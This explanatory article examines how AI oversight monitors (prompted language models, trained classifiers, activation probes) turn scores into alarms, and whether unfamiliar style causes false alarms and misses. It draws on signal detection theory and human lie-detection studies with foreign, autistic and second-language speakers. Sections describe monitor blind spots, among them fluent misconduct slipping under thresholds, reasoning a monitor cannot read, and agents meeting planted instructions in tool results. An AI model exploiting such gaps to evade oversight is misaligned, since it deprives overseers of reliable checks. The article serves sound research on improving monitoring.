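# When unfamiliar style looks like misbehavior to AI oversight monitors

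## What is an oversight monitor, and how can it go wrong?

An oversight monitor is a system that scores an AI model's text, reasoning or internal activations for signs of misconduct and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. Misconduct is whatever the monitor is meant to catch, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a task, however the model words it. AI companies use monitors because language models now write, code and act faster than people can check. The operator decides what happens after an alarm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) mentions blocking the response, replacing it with a safer action, or reviewing it in more depth.

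Monitors make two kinds of mistakes: false alarms, where they flag harmless behavior, and misses, where they fail to flag misconduct. Style is a suspected cause of both. People often mistake strange or foreign behavior for lying, and a monitor may do something similar with text in an unfamiliar style, meaning wording, tone, dialect or format that was rare in its training data. If so, it would flag an honest answer in an unusual dialect but miss a fluent, ordinary-sounding lie. Much of the evidence for this is indirect, because studies of monitors usually compare guilty cases with harmless ones without controlling for style.

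### Three kinds of monitor

The most direct way to build a monitor is to prompt a language model with a description of the misconduct and the text to check, then read its verdict. The text may be the monitored model's answer, its actions, or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI gave a monitor different parts of this record. The monitor did much better with only the chain of thought than with only actions and final answers, and it generally did best with everything.

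A language model can also judge its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation right after replying. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger language-model classifier flagged. That figure measures agreement between two monitors, so it could be just as high even if both were reacting to the same odd phrasing.

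A trained text classifier also reads text, but its developers have adjusted its weights using labeled examples of harmful and harmless text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made one from a small Claude model, using synthetic data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. What a classifier learns depends heavily on its examples. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 153,581 examples, and it improved mostly on kinds of misconduct that resembled those in the training set.

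An activation probe is a simple classifier that, instead of reading text, uses the watched model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or a piece of one). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran labeled prompts through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded the activations at a middle layer, and trained small classifiers to predict the labels. The watched model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute. They found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that one existing design raised too many alarms on the long prompts. Length is part of a prompt's format, not conduct, so this finding has some bearing on style, although long prompts also differ from short ones in content.

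Companies combine different kinds of monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, followed by a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Many of the best-documented monitors, including those of Zhang, Cunningham, Kramár and their colleagues, are designed to detect users misusing a model, not a model misbehaving. Monitors for model misbehavior work the same way, but they may not have the same error rates.

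### How a score becomes an alarm

A probe's output is a number between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, often written τ, and the system flags the text if the score is above τ. The score can change as the text unfolds. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) produces a new score at every token, and the system flags the text at the first token whose score exceeds τ.

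Operators usually choose the threshold τ by running the monitor on text they believe to be harmless and raising τ until the alarm rate is tolerable. If misconduct is rare, that rate has to be very low. Alfano and colleagues allowed alarms on at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. At that setting, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language-model monitor that read the text. Cunningham and colleagues were stricter and set their classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. Their final system, which adds a probe, flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

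A limit of this kind applies to the average across all ordinary chats, so a classifier can meet it while often flagging a rare style. Suppose that 1% of ordinary chats are in an uncommon dialect and that the classifier flags 5% of those. These false alarms use up only half of a 0.1% allowance (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005). If the remaining chats use up the other half, the classifier meets the limit but flags chats in the dialect about a hundred times as often as the rest. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes the general point that a cap on the overall false-alarm rate does not cap the rate within each group.

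A threshold chosen on one set of cases may also work poorly on another. Gao tested probes on an AI agent that met planted malicious instructions in the results of its tools. One probe scored a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two related monitors, with thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms, gave 18.7% and 20.0%. Each case contained ten attempts, and repetition makes false alarms more likely. A 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent steps gives a 40% chance of at least one. The sample of 38 cases is small and the experiment did not isolate the effect of style, but it shows that a monitor can rank texts well and still be useless at a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably low.

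### Style and conduct

The text a monitor reads can be relatively familiar or unfamiliar in style, and the behavior behind it can be harmless or harmful, which gives four cases.

| | Harmless | Guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | Silence is correct | An alarm is correct; **extra misses suspected** |
| Unfamiliar style | Silence is correct; **extra false alarms suspected** | An alarm is correct, though it may come for the wrong reason |

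The threshold τ links the two suspected errors. If odd but harmless text scores high, an operator with a fixed false-alarm allowance has to raise τ, and smoothly worded misconduct then scores below it. The monitor's response to misconduct in an unfamiliar style is harder to predict. The style may raise the score, so that the monitor flags the text for reasons that have little to do with the conduct, or the monitor may fail to make sense of the text and miss the misconduct.

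A proper test needs all four cells of the table. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues has 3,010 cases, half of which contain misbehavior, and pairs each answer that contains misbehavior with a harmless answer to the same request. Across 22 language models, those that missed fewer cases of misbehavior tended to raise more false alarms. But the wording of the two answers in a pair can differ in any way, so the benchmark compares only the table's columns, not its rows.

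### A suspicious judge or a confused one

Suppose a monitor flags more harmless texts when their style is odd. It may have become more suspicious in general, or it may no longer be able to tell misconduct from harmless behavior. Signal detection theory, a framework long used in the psychology of perception, separates the two. Let H be the hit rate, the share of misconduct that the monitor flags, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are then

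d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. One can picture the scores of harmless texts as one bell curve and the scores of misconduct as another, further to the right. The distance between their centers, in units of their spread, is d′. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is c, and a negative value means a suspicious judge.

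A monitor with H = 0.80 and F = 0.10 has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22, since z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28. It distinguishes misbehavior from acceptable behavior fairly well and is slightly inclined not to flag. Suppose that its false alarm rate triples to 0.30 when it reads text in an unfamiliar style.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
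| Odd text, suspicious judge | 0.945 | 0.30 | 2.12 | −0.54 |
| Odd text, confused judge | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The last two rows have the same false-alarm rate but different hit rates. The suspicious judge adds the same amount to the score of every odd text, whether or not it shows misbehavior, so both curves shift to the right while τ stays the same. A higher threshold for odd text would restore the original rates. With the confused judge, the two curves move closer together, so no threshold can restore both rates.

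A single accuracy figure doesn't show this distinction. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related task, in which a model decides whether to call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time.

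Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the same measures to AI oversight. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and each recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or broke exactly one. The recommendation and the reviews stayed fixed, while the attached account of how an assistant had supposedly reached its choice varied. As that account went from absent to detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the overseers rejected rose from 39% to 60%, mostly because of three of the five models. d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66 and c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, which is the pattern of a suspicious judge. Hit rates were at 99% or above throughout, so the d′ values depend on a statistical correction for extreme rates, and subtler errors might have produced different results. The experiment comes fairly close to testing presentation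 alone, but it doesn't test unfamiliar style, because the longer accounts made more claims and were written in ordinary English.

Response bias also depends on how the question is presented. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that changing the order of the answer options shifted language models' c by 0.78 on average and their d′ by only 0.16. So it makes little sense to call a model suspicious without specifying the prompt, and a comparison between two styles must use the same prompt for both.

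The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) covers the case where one is wider. Suppose the misconduct scores spread 1.5 times as widely as the harmless ones and average two units higher. Lowering the threshold until F rises from 0.10 to 0.30 then lowers the calculated d′ from 1.76 to 1.51, even though the monitor separates the cases exactly as well as before. So a small drop in d′ on text in an unfamiliar style is weak evidence that the monitor has become worse at separating the cases. Hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds would give stronger evidence than a single pair.

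### Three explanations for a flag on odd text

Even a solid finding that odd text draws more alarms would leave the cause open.

An unusual writing style may itself raise a monitor's score. Language models assign every text a log-probability, which is lower for less predictable text. If a monitor's score rose as log-probability fell, any rare style, such as old-fashioned courtesy, clipped notes or a regional dialect, would raise the score, and rarer styles would raise it more.

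Alternatively, the monitor may have picked up a surface feature that went with misconduct in training. If most of the hacking examples came in the slang of hacker forums, the slang alone could raise the score. Rarity would not be the cause, since the monitor would pass an equally rare style without the slang and flag a common phrase that had gone with misconduct. This mistake is easy to make in computer security, where, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful requests closely resemble valuable defensive ones. They therefore trained and tested their probes on harmless prompts that look like attacks. A harmless test case that shares surface features with misconduct is called a negative control.

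A monitor may also be unable to follow the text. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose output is accurate but in French, with a monitor that doesn't know French. The output may contain all the necessary information, but the monitor can't use it. The paper distinguishes this failure of legibility from one in which the model never wrote the information down. Reasoning that drifts away from plain English could cause the same legibility problem.

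The restaurant experiment shows how easy it is to mistake this last problem for distrust of style. In one version, the reviews had no labels showing which restaurant they described. For about 60% of the false alarms in that version, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not connect a review to a restaurant. When Chen and colleagues added labels, that reason disappeared and false alarms fell, for one model from 58% to 30% under the longest account. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but the fall in false alarms suggests that the missing labels mattered either way. Some of the extra suspicion remained even with labels.

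The three explanations should produce different results. If the monitor reacts only to rarity, c would fall on odd text and d′ would stay about the same. If it can't follow the text, d′ should usually fall and the monitor should make misses as well as false alarms, unless the misconduct is as obvious as it was in the restaurant tasks. If it relies on a learned surface feature, either pattern could appear, depending on whether misconduct in the odd style also has that feature. Another test would be to put a plain translation next to the odd text. This should help a monitor that couldn't follow the text much more than one that reacts to the rarity or the slang.

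## Do people take strange behavior for lying?

*Fishy-Looking Liars* (Bond, Omar and colleagues, 1992) proposed that people mistake strange behavior for lying. Under its expectancy-violation model, people infer deception from nonverbal behavior that breaks the norms for a situation.

*An Investigation of Accuracy and Bias in Cross-Cultural Lie Detection* (Castillo, Tyson and Mallard, 2014) describes how a listener may come to take strange behavior for lying. The listener starts with a sense of what is acceptable, such as how much eye contact a speaker should make. When the speaker goes outside that range, the listener becomes more alert to details and looks for a reason. If no plausible innocent reason comes to mind, the listener may conclude that the speaker is lying. The more often the speaker breaks the norm, the more dishonest they should seem.

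None of these steps requires the behavior to actually be related to lying. A listener who reasons this way would suspect odd speakers more whether or not they lied, and so, like a suspicious judge, would have a lower c and about the same d′.

Bond and colleagues tested the model in three experiments, two in the United States and one in India. Speakers did something weird, such as raising an arm, tilting their head or staring, while they described people they knew. Other participants watched videotapes of the speakers and judged whether they were being deceptive. The American observers were undergraduates and the Indian observers could not read, but both groups inferred deception from the weird behavior.

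Staring is especially useful here because most people think liars look away. If observers only compared speakers with that stereotype, staring should have made a speaker seem more honest. The experiments are fairly close to the question of style because they are about manner rather than conduct. But they deal with gestures and gaze, so they apply only by analogy to a monitor that reads text.

People may also rely on particular signs of lying. *Theory of deception judgments* (1990), a dissertation, compares a cue theory, in which people infer lying from a fixed set of behaviors, with a discrepancy theory, in which they infer it when a speaker departs from what they expected of that particular message. Two studies manipulated what observers expected a lie to contain. The observers' judgments depended both on whether the speaker looked away and on departures from the specific expectation. The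 results favored the discrepancy theory on balance, but the dissertation proposes combining the two. An AI monitor could likewise react both to rarity and to learned surface features.

### Unexpected or inappropriate?

The expectancy-violation model treats breaking a norm and surprising the observer as the same thing. In 2000, Levine and colleagues objected that they are different. Castillo and colleagues recount the example of a person who is expected to be rude but is polite instead, which is surprising but breaks no norm. Conversely, a colleague who always stares at people breaks a norm without surprising anyone.

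To test whether surprise caused the suspicion, Levine and colleagues led some observers to expect the odd behavior before they saw it. Observers found the odd speakers less credible whether or not they had expected the behavior. Levine and colleagues therefore proposed a norm-violation model, in which people judge whether behavior is appropriate separately from whether they expected it, and a speaker who breaks a norm loses credibility either way.

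This result doesn't rule out the older expectancy-violation model entirely. In that model, people suspect a lie when they see no innocent reason for odd behavior, and a warning tells observers that a speaker will behave oddly but not why. Telling them that the speaker has a stiff neck would test that step better. A short warning may also be too weak to change expectations built up over a lifetime.

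The difference between the models would matter for correcting an AI monitor. Log-probability measures how expected a text is, not how appropriate. If a monitor flags an unfamiliar style because it is rare, more training text in that style should help. If the monitor has learned to treat the style as improper, more text might do little unless it is labeled harmless.

Emergency calls are a more realistic case than arm raising. *Failing to Express Emotion on 911 Calls Triggers Suspicion Through Violating Expectations* (Salerno, Bean and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies using real and simulated calls about violent crimes. When callers showed little emotion, both laypeople and police officers suspected them more of involvement in the crime and were more willing to treat them as suspects. Speaking calmly is normal in most situations and seems strange only in a few, such as reporting a violent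 crime, so listeners seem to judge a manner by its context and not only by whether it is unusual in general.

Salerno and colleagues also give a reason why calm callers seem guilty. When someone does wrong, people tend to sort those involved into perpetrators and victims, which psychologists call moral typecasting. Listeners thought that callers who showed little emotion were more capable of doing harm and less capable of being harmed. In one version of the theory, the calm surprises listeners, which changes whether they see the caller as a perpetrator or a victim. In another, a calm voice makes the caller seem less vulnerable even if it surprises nobody.

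Police have made this mistake in real investigations. Salerno and colleagues mention Gary Gauger, who falsely confessed to killing his parents after detectives decided that his voice on the 911 call was too flat. Police suspected 16-year-old Jeffrey Deskovic for the opposite reason, because he seemed "overly distraught" after a classmate's murder. Such cases come from known wrongful convictions, so they don't show how often an unexpected manner misleads police. The experiments are better evidence that it can, although they only cover a situation in which people expect strong emotion, and most participants were White.

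In *From 911 Caller to Suspect* (Bean et al., 2026), participants brought up the caller's emotionality unprompted more often than anything else, at rates of 77% to 85% across studies. They were less suspicious of callers who seemed more urgent and emotional. This is a correlation between two impressions, and a listener who already distrusts a caller may hear less distress in the caller's voice. The researchers also used the same scripts for male and female callers. Police officers were more suspicious of the men, but laypeople were not, so some listeners reacted to who was speaking even though the words were identical.

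### What people believe about liars

If people judge speakers by norms, one might expect their ideas about liars to vary from place to place. *A World of Lies* (Global Deception Research Team, 2006) considered two hypotheses. The first was that people everywhere share one stereotype of liars, perhaps because they believe liars feel fear, shame or mental strain and associate those states with the same outward signs. The second was that each culture associates lying with departures from its own norms, so the supposed signs of lying differ as much as the norms do.

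The team first asked 2,320 people in 58 countries how they could tell when someone was lying. People could give as many answers as they liked, and 63.66% said that liars avoid eye contact. This was the most common answer in 51 of the 58 countries. The next most common answers were that liars are nervous (28.15%), that they are incoherent (25.30%) and that their body movements give them away (25.04%). In a typical country, the popularity of the 19 most common beliefs had a correlation of 0.80 with their popularity in the rest of the world, where 1 would be a perfect match.

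A second study used a ten-item questionnaire in 63 countries, most of which had also been in the first study. This time 71.5% of respondents said that liars make less eye contact, 65.2% that they shift their posture more, and 62.2% that they tell longer stories than usual. Respondents agreed less about nerves, with 54.9% saying that liars act nervous and 27.0% that they act calm. Either a nervous speaker or a calm one can therefore match someone's idea of a liar.

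In some places, people's answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. In the United Arab Emirates, only 20% of people mentioned eye contact in the first study, but 65% in the second chose the answer that liars make less of it. Most participants in both studies were students, which may make countries look more alike than they are.

The surveys are strong evidence that people share a stereotype about eye contact. They are weaker evidence against the second hypothesis, because they asked people what liars do and did not show them anyone to judge. People asked to list signs of lying will think of familiar ones, and they can't list every strange thing a speaker might do. Someone could believe that liars look away and also distrust a stranger who tilts their head. Between 10% and 15% of people in the first study did mention unspecified changes in a liar's behavior, which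 is close to saying that liars act oddly.

The team suggests that so many people believe liars avoid eye contact because the stereotype serves to discourage lying, not to describe it. Parents can't watch their children all the time, so they have a reason to teach them that lying is shameful and that other people can tell. People everywhere associate looking away with shame, so the liar in the stereotype looks away. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation may be speculative.

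### What liars actually do

The stereotype that liars look away is inaccurate. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) pooled 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues to deception and found that most of the links were weak or absent. The Global Deception Research Team point out that people look away almost as often when they tell the truth as when they lie. A judge who treats looking away as a sign of lying will therefore wrongly suspect truthful people and miss liars who keep eye contact.

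Even the stronger links may be doubtful. The blog post *Don't believe people who say they can look at your face* (2019) quotes the abstract of a simulation study by Luke, who found that many published effects may be greatly inflated. Causes include publication bias (studies with striking results are more likely to be published), the small number of estimates for some cues, and studies with too little statistical power. Luke concluded that the existing research can't show whether any particular cue is real.

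People are bad at detecting lies from behavior, as we would expect if it reveals so little. Western observers average about 54% correct in experiments where guessing would give 50%. A judge who favors neither answer would get that result with H = 0.54 and F = 0.46, or a d′ of only about 0.2.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine, who led the work on the norm-violation model, explains on his page *Deception and Deception Detection* that people's accuracy in detecting lies is slightly above chance because a few people lie so badly that they usually give themselves away. Most people lie fairly well, and how honest they seem has almost nothing to do with how honest they are. Some people come across as more believable than others, which Levine attributes to a combination of 11 behaviors and impressions.

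### Autistic speakers

Many autistic people avoid eye contact or make repetitive movements, both of which fit the stereotype of a liar. Researchers can therefore study how observers judge these behaviors without asking speakers to fake them. *The Effect of Autism Spectrum Disorder Behaviours on Perceived Deception and Credibility* (Lim, 2020) examined whether the behaviors make autistic people seem dishonest.

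The first four experiments used videos of non-autistic people in interviews. In each video the speaker either behaved normally or showed one of five behaviors common among autistic people, such as looking away, moving repetitively or speaking with little visible emotion. Each experiment had between 161 and 463 participants, and the results varied widely. Lim's combined analysis found that each behavior made speakers seem more deceptive and less credible, but the effects were small.

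In *The effect of autistic behaviors on evaluations of deception and credibility*, a paper from the same research group, speakers talked about their own lives so that the judgments would resemble those made in everyday social situations rather than in a courtroom. The effects were weak there too. In another of the group's papers, *Atypical behaviours found in some mental health conditions negatively affect judgments*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2022) showed videos of actors to 392 people and again found that unusual behavior lowered judgments of honesty and credibility.

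For the fifth experiment, Lim recorded interviews with 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic people and had 1,410 others rate the speakers' truthfulness or credibility. Truthful autistic speakers seemed more deceptive than truthful non-autistic speakers. The speakers' overall presentation as having a disorder explained the difference, rather than how much they looked away, moved repetitively or showed any other target behavior. In Flinders University's *Concerns about judgement of autistic adults* (2021), Lim likewise said that none of the behaviors on its own was directly linked to lower credibility.

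Viewers may have responded to a combination of small peculiarities, which would fit Levine's view that several behaviors together make a person seem honest or dishonest. They may also have noticed signs of a disorder and held them against the speaker, which would be prejudice against a group more than a reaction to strange behavior. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. It also doesn't isolate manner, because the speakers gave their own answers, which may have differed in content as well as manner. The videos of actors allow more control over manner, but the effects in those videos were small.

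If AI monitors worked in a similar way, changing one conspicuous feature of an unfamiliar style might not stop the false alarms. For example, a developer could remove the slang from a text, and the monitor might still react to the combination of the text's sentence rhythm, politeness and layout.

### Staged behavior and everyday judgment

In a staged experiment, the experimenter decides who behaves oddly. A speaker who raises an arm on instruction isn't doing it out of guilt, so if observers trust the speaker less, the gesture is the likely cause. Recordings of natural behavior can't show this as clearly, because some people who behave oddly may have something to hide.

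But an obvious oddity, such as raising an arm while describing a friend, may produce a stronger reaction than the milder ones people meet every day. The small effects in Lim's experiments suggest that more ordinary peculiarities arouse less suspicion, at least when they occur one at a time.

Also, a speaker who tilts their head may seem less honest than one who doesn't, but still be believed. In Levine's research, people always judged more than half of the messages they heard to be honest, a tendency known as truth bias. How much a drop in perceived honesty raises false alarms depends on how many honest speakers it pushes over the observer's threshold for disbelief, which an average rating doesn't show.

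Experiments also make people think about lying when they otherwise might not. Levine's truth-default theory holds that people presume honesty unless something prompts them to doubt it. Asking participants to judge whether someone is lying is such a prompt. Without it, they might think a dinner guest who stares is only rude or tired.

Short videos leave out much of what people use to catch lies in daily life. According to Levine, most people discover lies later, through a confession or evidence that contradicts what someone said. Knowing a speaker's motives can also help. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) created an incentive that predicted who would lie. Judges who knew about the incentive and saw the speaker's behavior distinguished lies from truths almost perfectly. Real motives are rarely so clear, but the result shows how little a judge may learn from a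 video of behavior alone.

An AI monitor is in some ways more like a participant in a lie-detection experiment than someone in an ordinary conversation. It is instructed or trained to look for misconduct in every text, and it usually doesn't know the writer well enough to recognize a harmless habit. A monitor that reads only the model's final answer also has little evidence besides the wording. One that can compare the answer with the model's actions has evidence closer to what people use to catch lies in everyday life.

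## Are truthful speakers from another culture suspected more?

People from different cultures behave differently in conversation even when telling the truth. If listeners mistake strange behavior for lying, we would expect them to wrongly suspect foreigners more often than compatriots.

Vrij and Winkel (1991), in *Cultural Patterns in Dutch and Surinam Nonverbal Behavior*, compared the behavior of white Dutch people and Black Surinamese people living in the Netherlands. They approached shoppers and gave half of them headphones to hide. A police officer then questioned each shopper, and those with headphones had to deny having them. Whether or not they lied, the Surinamese shoppers looked at the officer less, smiled more, stumbled over their words more, spoke more slowly and moved more than the Dutch shoppers.

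Liars in this study said "ah" more often, spoke faster, touched their bodies less and, while listening, moved their hands and arms less. Apart from the stumbles, the Surinamese manner had little in common with lying, and in speed and movement it was the opposite. An officer who knew these signs would have had some reason to find the Surinamese manner more honest.

Vrij and Winkel filmed Surinamese and Dutch actors giving a statement in two versions, one with the smiles and gestures typical of white Dutch people and one with those typical of Surinamese people. White Dutch police officers found actors of either origin more suspicious when they used the Surinamese smiles and gestures.

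The actors' origin itself did not count against them. *Police-Citizen Interaction and Nonverbal Communication* (Vrij and Winkel, 1992) reports two experiments, with 176 and 192 officers, that found no sign that officers judged Surinamese citizens more negatively than Dutch ones. In the four experiments described in *Impression Formation Framework on Police Prejudice* (Vrij, 1993), 798 officers watched interviews from an imagined door-to-door inquiry into a rape. Black skin improved their impression of the person, but Surinamese manners worsened it. Manner also affected impressions in the 1992 experiments, except when a citizen held beliefs unlike the officers' own, which itself made a bad impression.

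A 1994 experiment by the same pair tested something closer to wording. They played 175 officers a tape of a citizen being questioned while showing a slide of either a Dutch or a Surinamese person. The speech style and fluency typical of Surinamese speakers made officers judge the citizen more negatively, but accent and skin color did not. That style includes more indirect answers.

People of both origins appeared with both manners, so these experiments separate manner from group membership, which Lim's recordings of autistic speakers could not do. They are among the closest human tests of style alone. But the Surinamese manner includes looking away and stumbling over words, which many people associate with lying, so the officers may have reacted to these supposed signs of lying rather than to unfamiliarity. And as Castillo and colleagues point out, the officers only gave impressions and didn't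 have to decide who was lying, so the experiments don't provide a false-alarm rate.

### Australians judging Colombians

To fill that gap, Castillo and colleagues showed 71 Australian students 24 video clips of people talking about a mock computer crime. Eight clips showed Australians speaking English, eight showed Colombians speaking English as a second language, and eight showed Colombians speaking Spanish. In each set, four speakers lied and four told the truth. Some students watched with sound and others without. After each clip, the students decided whether the speaker was lying.

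The table gives the share of liars that students called liars (H) and the share of truthful speakers that they called liars (F). The columns marked "from rates" give d′ and c calculated from H and F. The published figures are averages over the students and, in this table, combine the versions with and without sound.

| Speakers | H | F | d′ from rates | d′ published | c from rates | c published |
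|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australians, in English | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.65 | −0.58 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Colombians, in English | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 | about 0 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Colombians, in Spanish | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The two sets of figures agree well but differ slightly, because the average of many students' d′ values is not the same as the d′ of their average rates. Each student also saw only four liars and four truth-tellers of each kind, so many must have had rates of exactly 0 or 1. At those rates z is infinite, and researchers have to substitute a less extreme value.

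Students were about equally inclined to believe the Colombians who spoke Spanish and the Australians. They were generally suspicious only of the Colombians who spoke English. So suspicion does not simply grow with unfamiliarity. To an Australian who knows no Spanish, a conversation in Spanish is surely stranger than one in accented English, yet students wrongly suspected 33% of the truthful Colombians speaking Spanish and 58% of those speaking English.

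Trustworthiness ratings followed the same order. On a scale from 6 to 42, the Colombians averaged 22.5 in English and 27.0 in Spanish, while the Australians averaged 26.7.

Castillo and colleagues conclude that students were more suspicious of Colombians than of Australians. The average c supports this (0.06 against 0.32), but the difference comes entirely from the liars. Students suspected 49% of lying Colombians, averaging over the two languages, and 25% of lying Australians. Among truthful speakers, they suspected about 46% of the Colombians and 49% of the Australians. So being Colombian made no overall difference to false alarms, but speaking a second language did.

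### Charity or visible effort?

Why would the same audience trust Colombians in Spanish and distrust them in English? Castillo and colleagues consider two explanations.

In a 2000 study of lie detection among Americans, Jordanians and Indians, Bond and Atoum suggested that hearing an unknown language reminds listeners how little they know about the speaker's culture, so they give the speaker the benefit of the doubt. This fits the expectancy-violation model, since a foreign language immediately gives listeners an innocent explanation for odd behavior. Listeners may be less charitable to someone speaking imperfect English, because they think they understand the speaker and judge by their usual standards.

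The other explanation is that speaking a second language takes visible effort. The speaker has to search for words and may be nervous about mistakes, and people commonly take hesitation and nervousness as signs of lying.

The results from the silent clips support the explanation that students reacted to visible effort. Students who watched without sound couldn't be charitable toward a language they didn't hear, but they still distrusted Colombians speaking English more than Colombians speaking Spanish. The gap in c between the two groups was 0.55 with sound and 0.45 without it, and the difference between those gaps was not statistically significant. Charity might account for the remaining 0.10, but most of the effect must have come from what students could see. Some students might have recognized English from the speakers' lips, but that alone seems unlikely to have kept the gap so large.

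The clips came from Castillo's doctoral research, which had measured 14 behaviors and found visible differences. When speaking Spanish, Colombians gestured more with their hands and arms and answered questions considerably faster. Castillo and colleagues could not test whether these differences caused the suspicion, so attributing it to visible effort remains an inference.

Cheng and Broadhurst (2005) found similar evidence in an earlier experiment that did not involve a foreign culture. They interviewed 31 university students in Hong Kong, who either lied or told the truth about their opinion of capital punishment. Some spoke Cantonese, their mother tongue, and others spoke English. Another 27 students then judged the interviews.

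The judges called both liars and truth-tellers liars more often when the speakers used English than when they used Cantonese, so H and F were both higher for English. We would expect this if speaking English made people look more dishonest. The speakers and judges were students in the same city, so a clash of cultural norms is an unlikely cause.

The Hong Kong students also looked away more and moved their hands, arms, legs and feet more when they spoke English. But the Colombians made fewer hand gestures to accompany their words in English. If visible effort explains the suspicion in both places, no single movement accounts for it. Judges may respond to a general impression of strain, much as Lim's viewers responded to autistic speakers' overall presentation rather than any single behavior.

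The Hong Kong results are weak evidence by themselves. Cheng and Broadhurst described the differences without reporting statistical tests, and some speakers mixed the two languages during their interviews.

Listeners may still be charitable to foreigners in some cases. Bond and Atoum found that people tended to believe foreigners. Akehurst, Arnhold and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating deception in second language speakers*, suggest that this result looks so different from most others because the foreigners were speaking their own languages. Bond and Atoum also observed that listeners blamed speakers whose foreign accents they could not understand. Listeners may therefore excuse a foreigner for speaking another language but not for speaking the listeners' language badly.

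But people don't always lean toward believing speakers of a language they don't know. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018), 123 Australian students who weren't fluent in German judged 12 recordings of people speaking it. They believed the speakers 49% of the time, whereas Australian students in the Colombian experiment believed Spanish speakers about 64% of the time. German judges, who understood the language, believed 55% of a larger set of recordings. The two German sets had only a few recordings in common, so the comparison is imprecise, but it doesn't support the idea that people are more likely to believe a speaker they can't understand.

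### Few speakers, and some odd Australians

Law and colleagues' data also help gauge how much the results depend on the choice of speakers. Across the 12 German recordings, the share of judges who believed the speaker ranged from 24% to 81%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

Castillo and colleagues had only four truthful speakers of each kind. If those speakers varied as much as the Germans, the difference between two random sets of four would have a standard deviation of about 12 points (17 × √(2/4)). The false-alarm rate for Colombians speaking English was 9 points higher than for Australians, a difference that could easily be due to which speakers were in the clips. It was 25 points higher than for Colombians speaking Spanish, which chance is less likely to explain but still could. The longer set of recordings that Germans judged varied even more, with a standard deviation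 of 23.5 points. Using that figure would raise the standard deviation of the difference to about 17 points.

The paper's significance tests don't remove this doubt, because they test whether other students would react the same way to these clips, not whether students would react the same way to other Colombians and Australians. The researchers did choose clips whose speakers were similarly attractive, friendly, interesting and likeable, which should have reduced the variation between speakers.

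Students did much worse than chance on the Australian clips, suspecting 49% of the truthful Australians but only 25% of the liars. They also rated the liars as more trustworthy. Castillo and colleagues reviewed the clips and found no peculiar behavior and no single speaker whom students overwhelmingly distrusted. They left the result unexplained.

A coincidental mismatch between looks and honesty might explain the below-chance result. The Australians judging German speech also scored below chance, at 45% correct, and Law and colleagues suggest that some of their honest speakers looked dishonest and some of their liars looked honest. With four truthful and four lying Australian speakers, a few mild mismatches could push d′ below zero without any clip standing out.

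Whatever the cause, the Australian clips make a poor baseline for measuring bias against foreigners. The comparison between Colombians speaking English and Colombians speaking Spanish doesn't depend on those clips, so the finding about second languages is sounder than the one about culture.

### Other second-language speakers

Later studies mostly agree that people trust second-language speakers less. *Observers' accuracy in detecting deception in non-native speakers versus native speakers* (2022), a systematic review, covered 11 studies. In most of them, judges tended to call native speakers truthful and non-native speakers liars. In one experiment, *Detecting deception in second-language speakers*, 51 students judged 30 people who had lied or told the truth about a transgression. The students were more inclined to believe native speakers, and when judging truthful speakers, they were more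 confident in their judgments of the native ones.

In *The effect of target language proficiency on deception detection among undergraduate students*, Solodukhin had 132 observers judge whether 56 native, advanced, intermediate and beginner speakers of English were telling the truth. Observers were biased toward believing only the native speakers, so even advanced speakers were trusted less.

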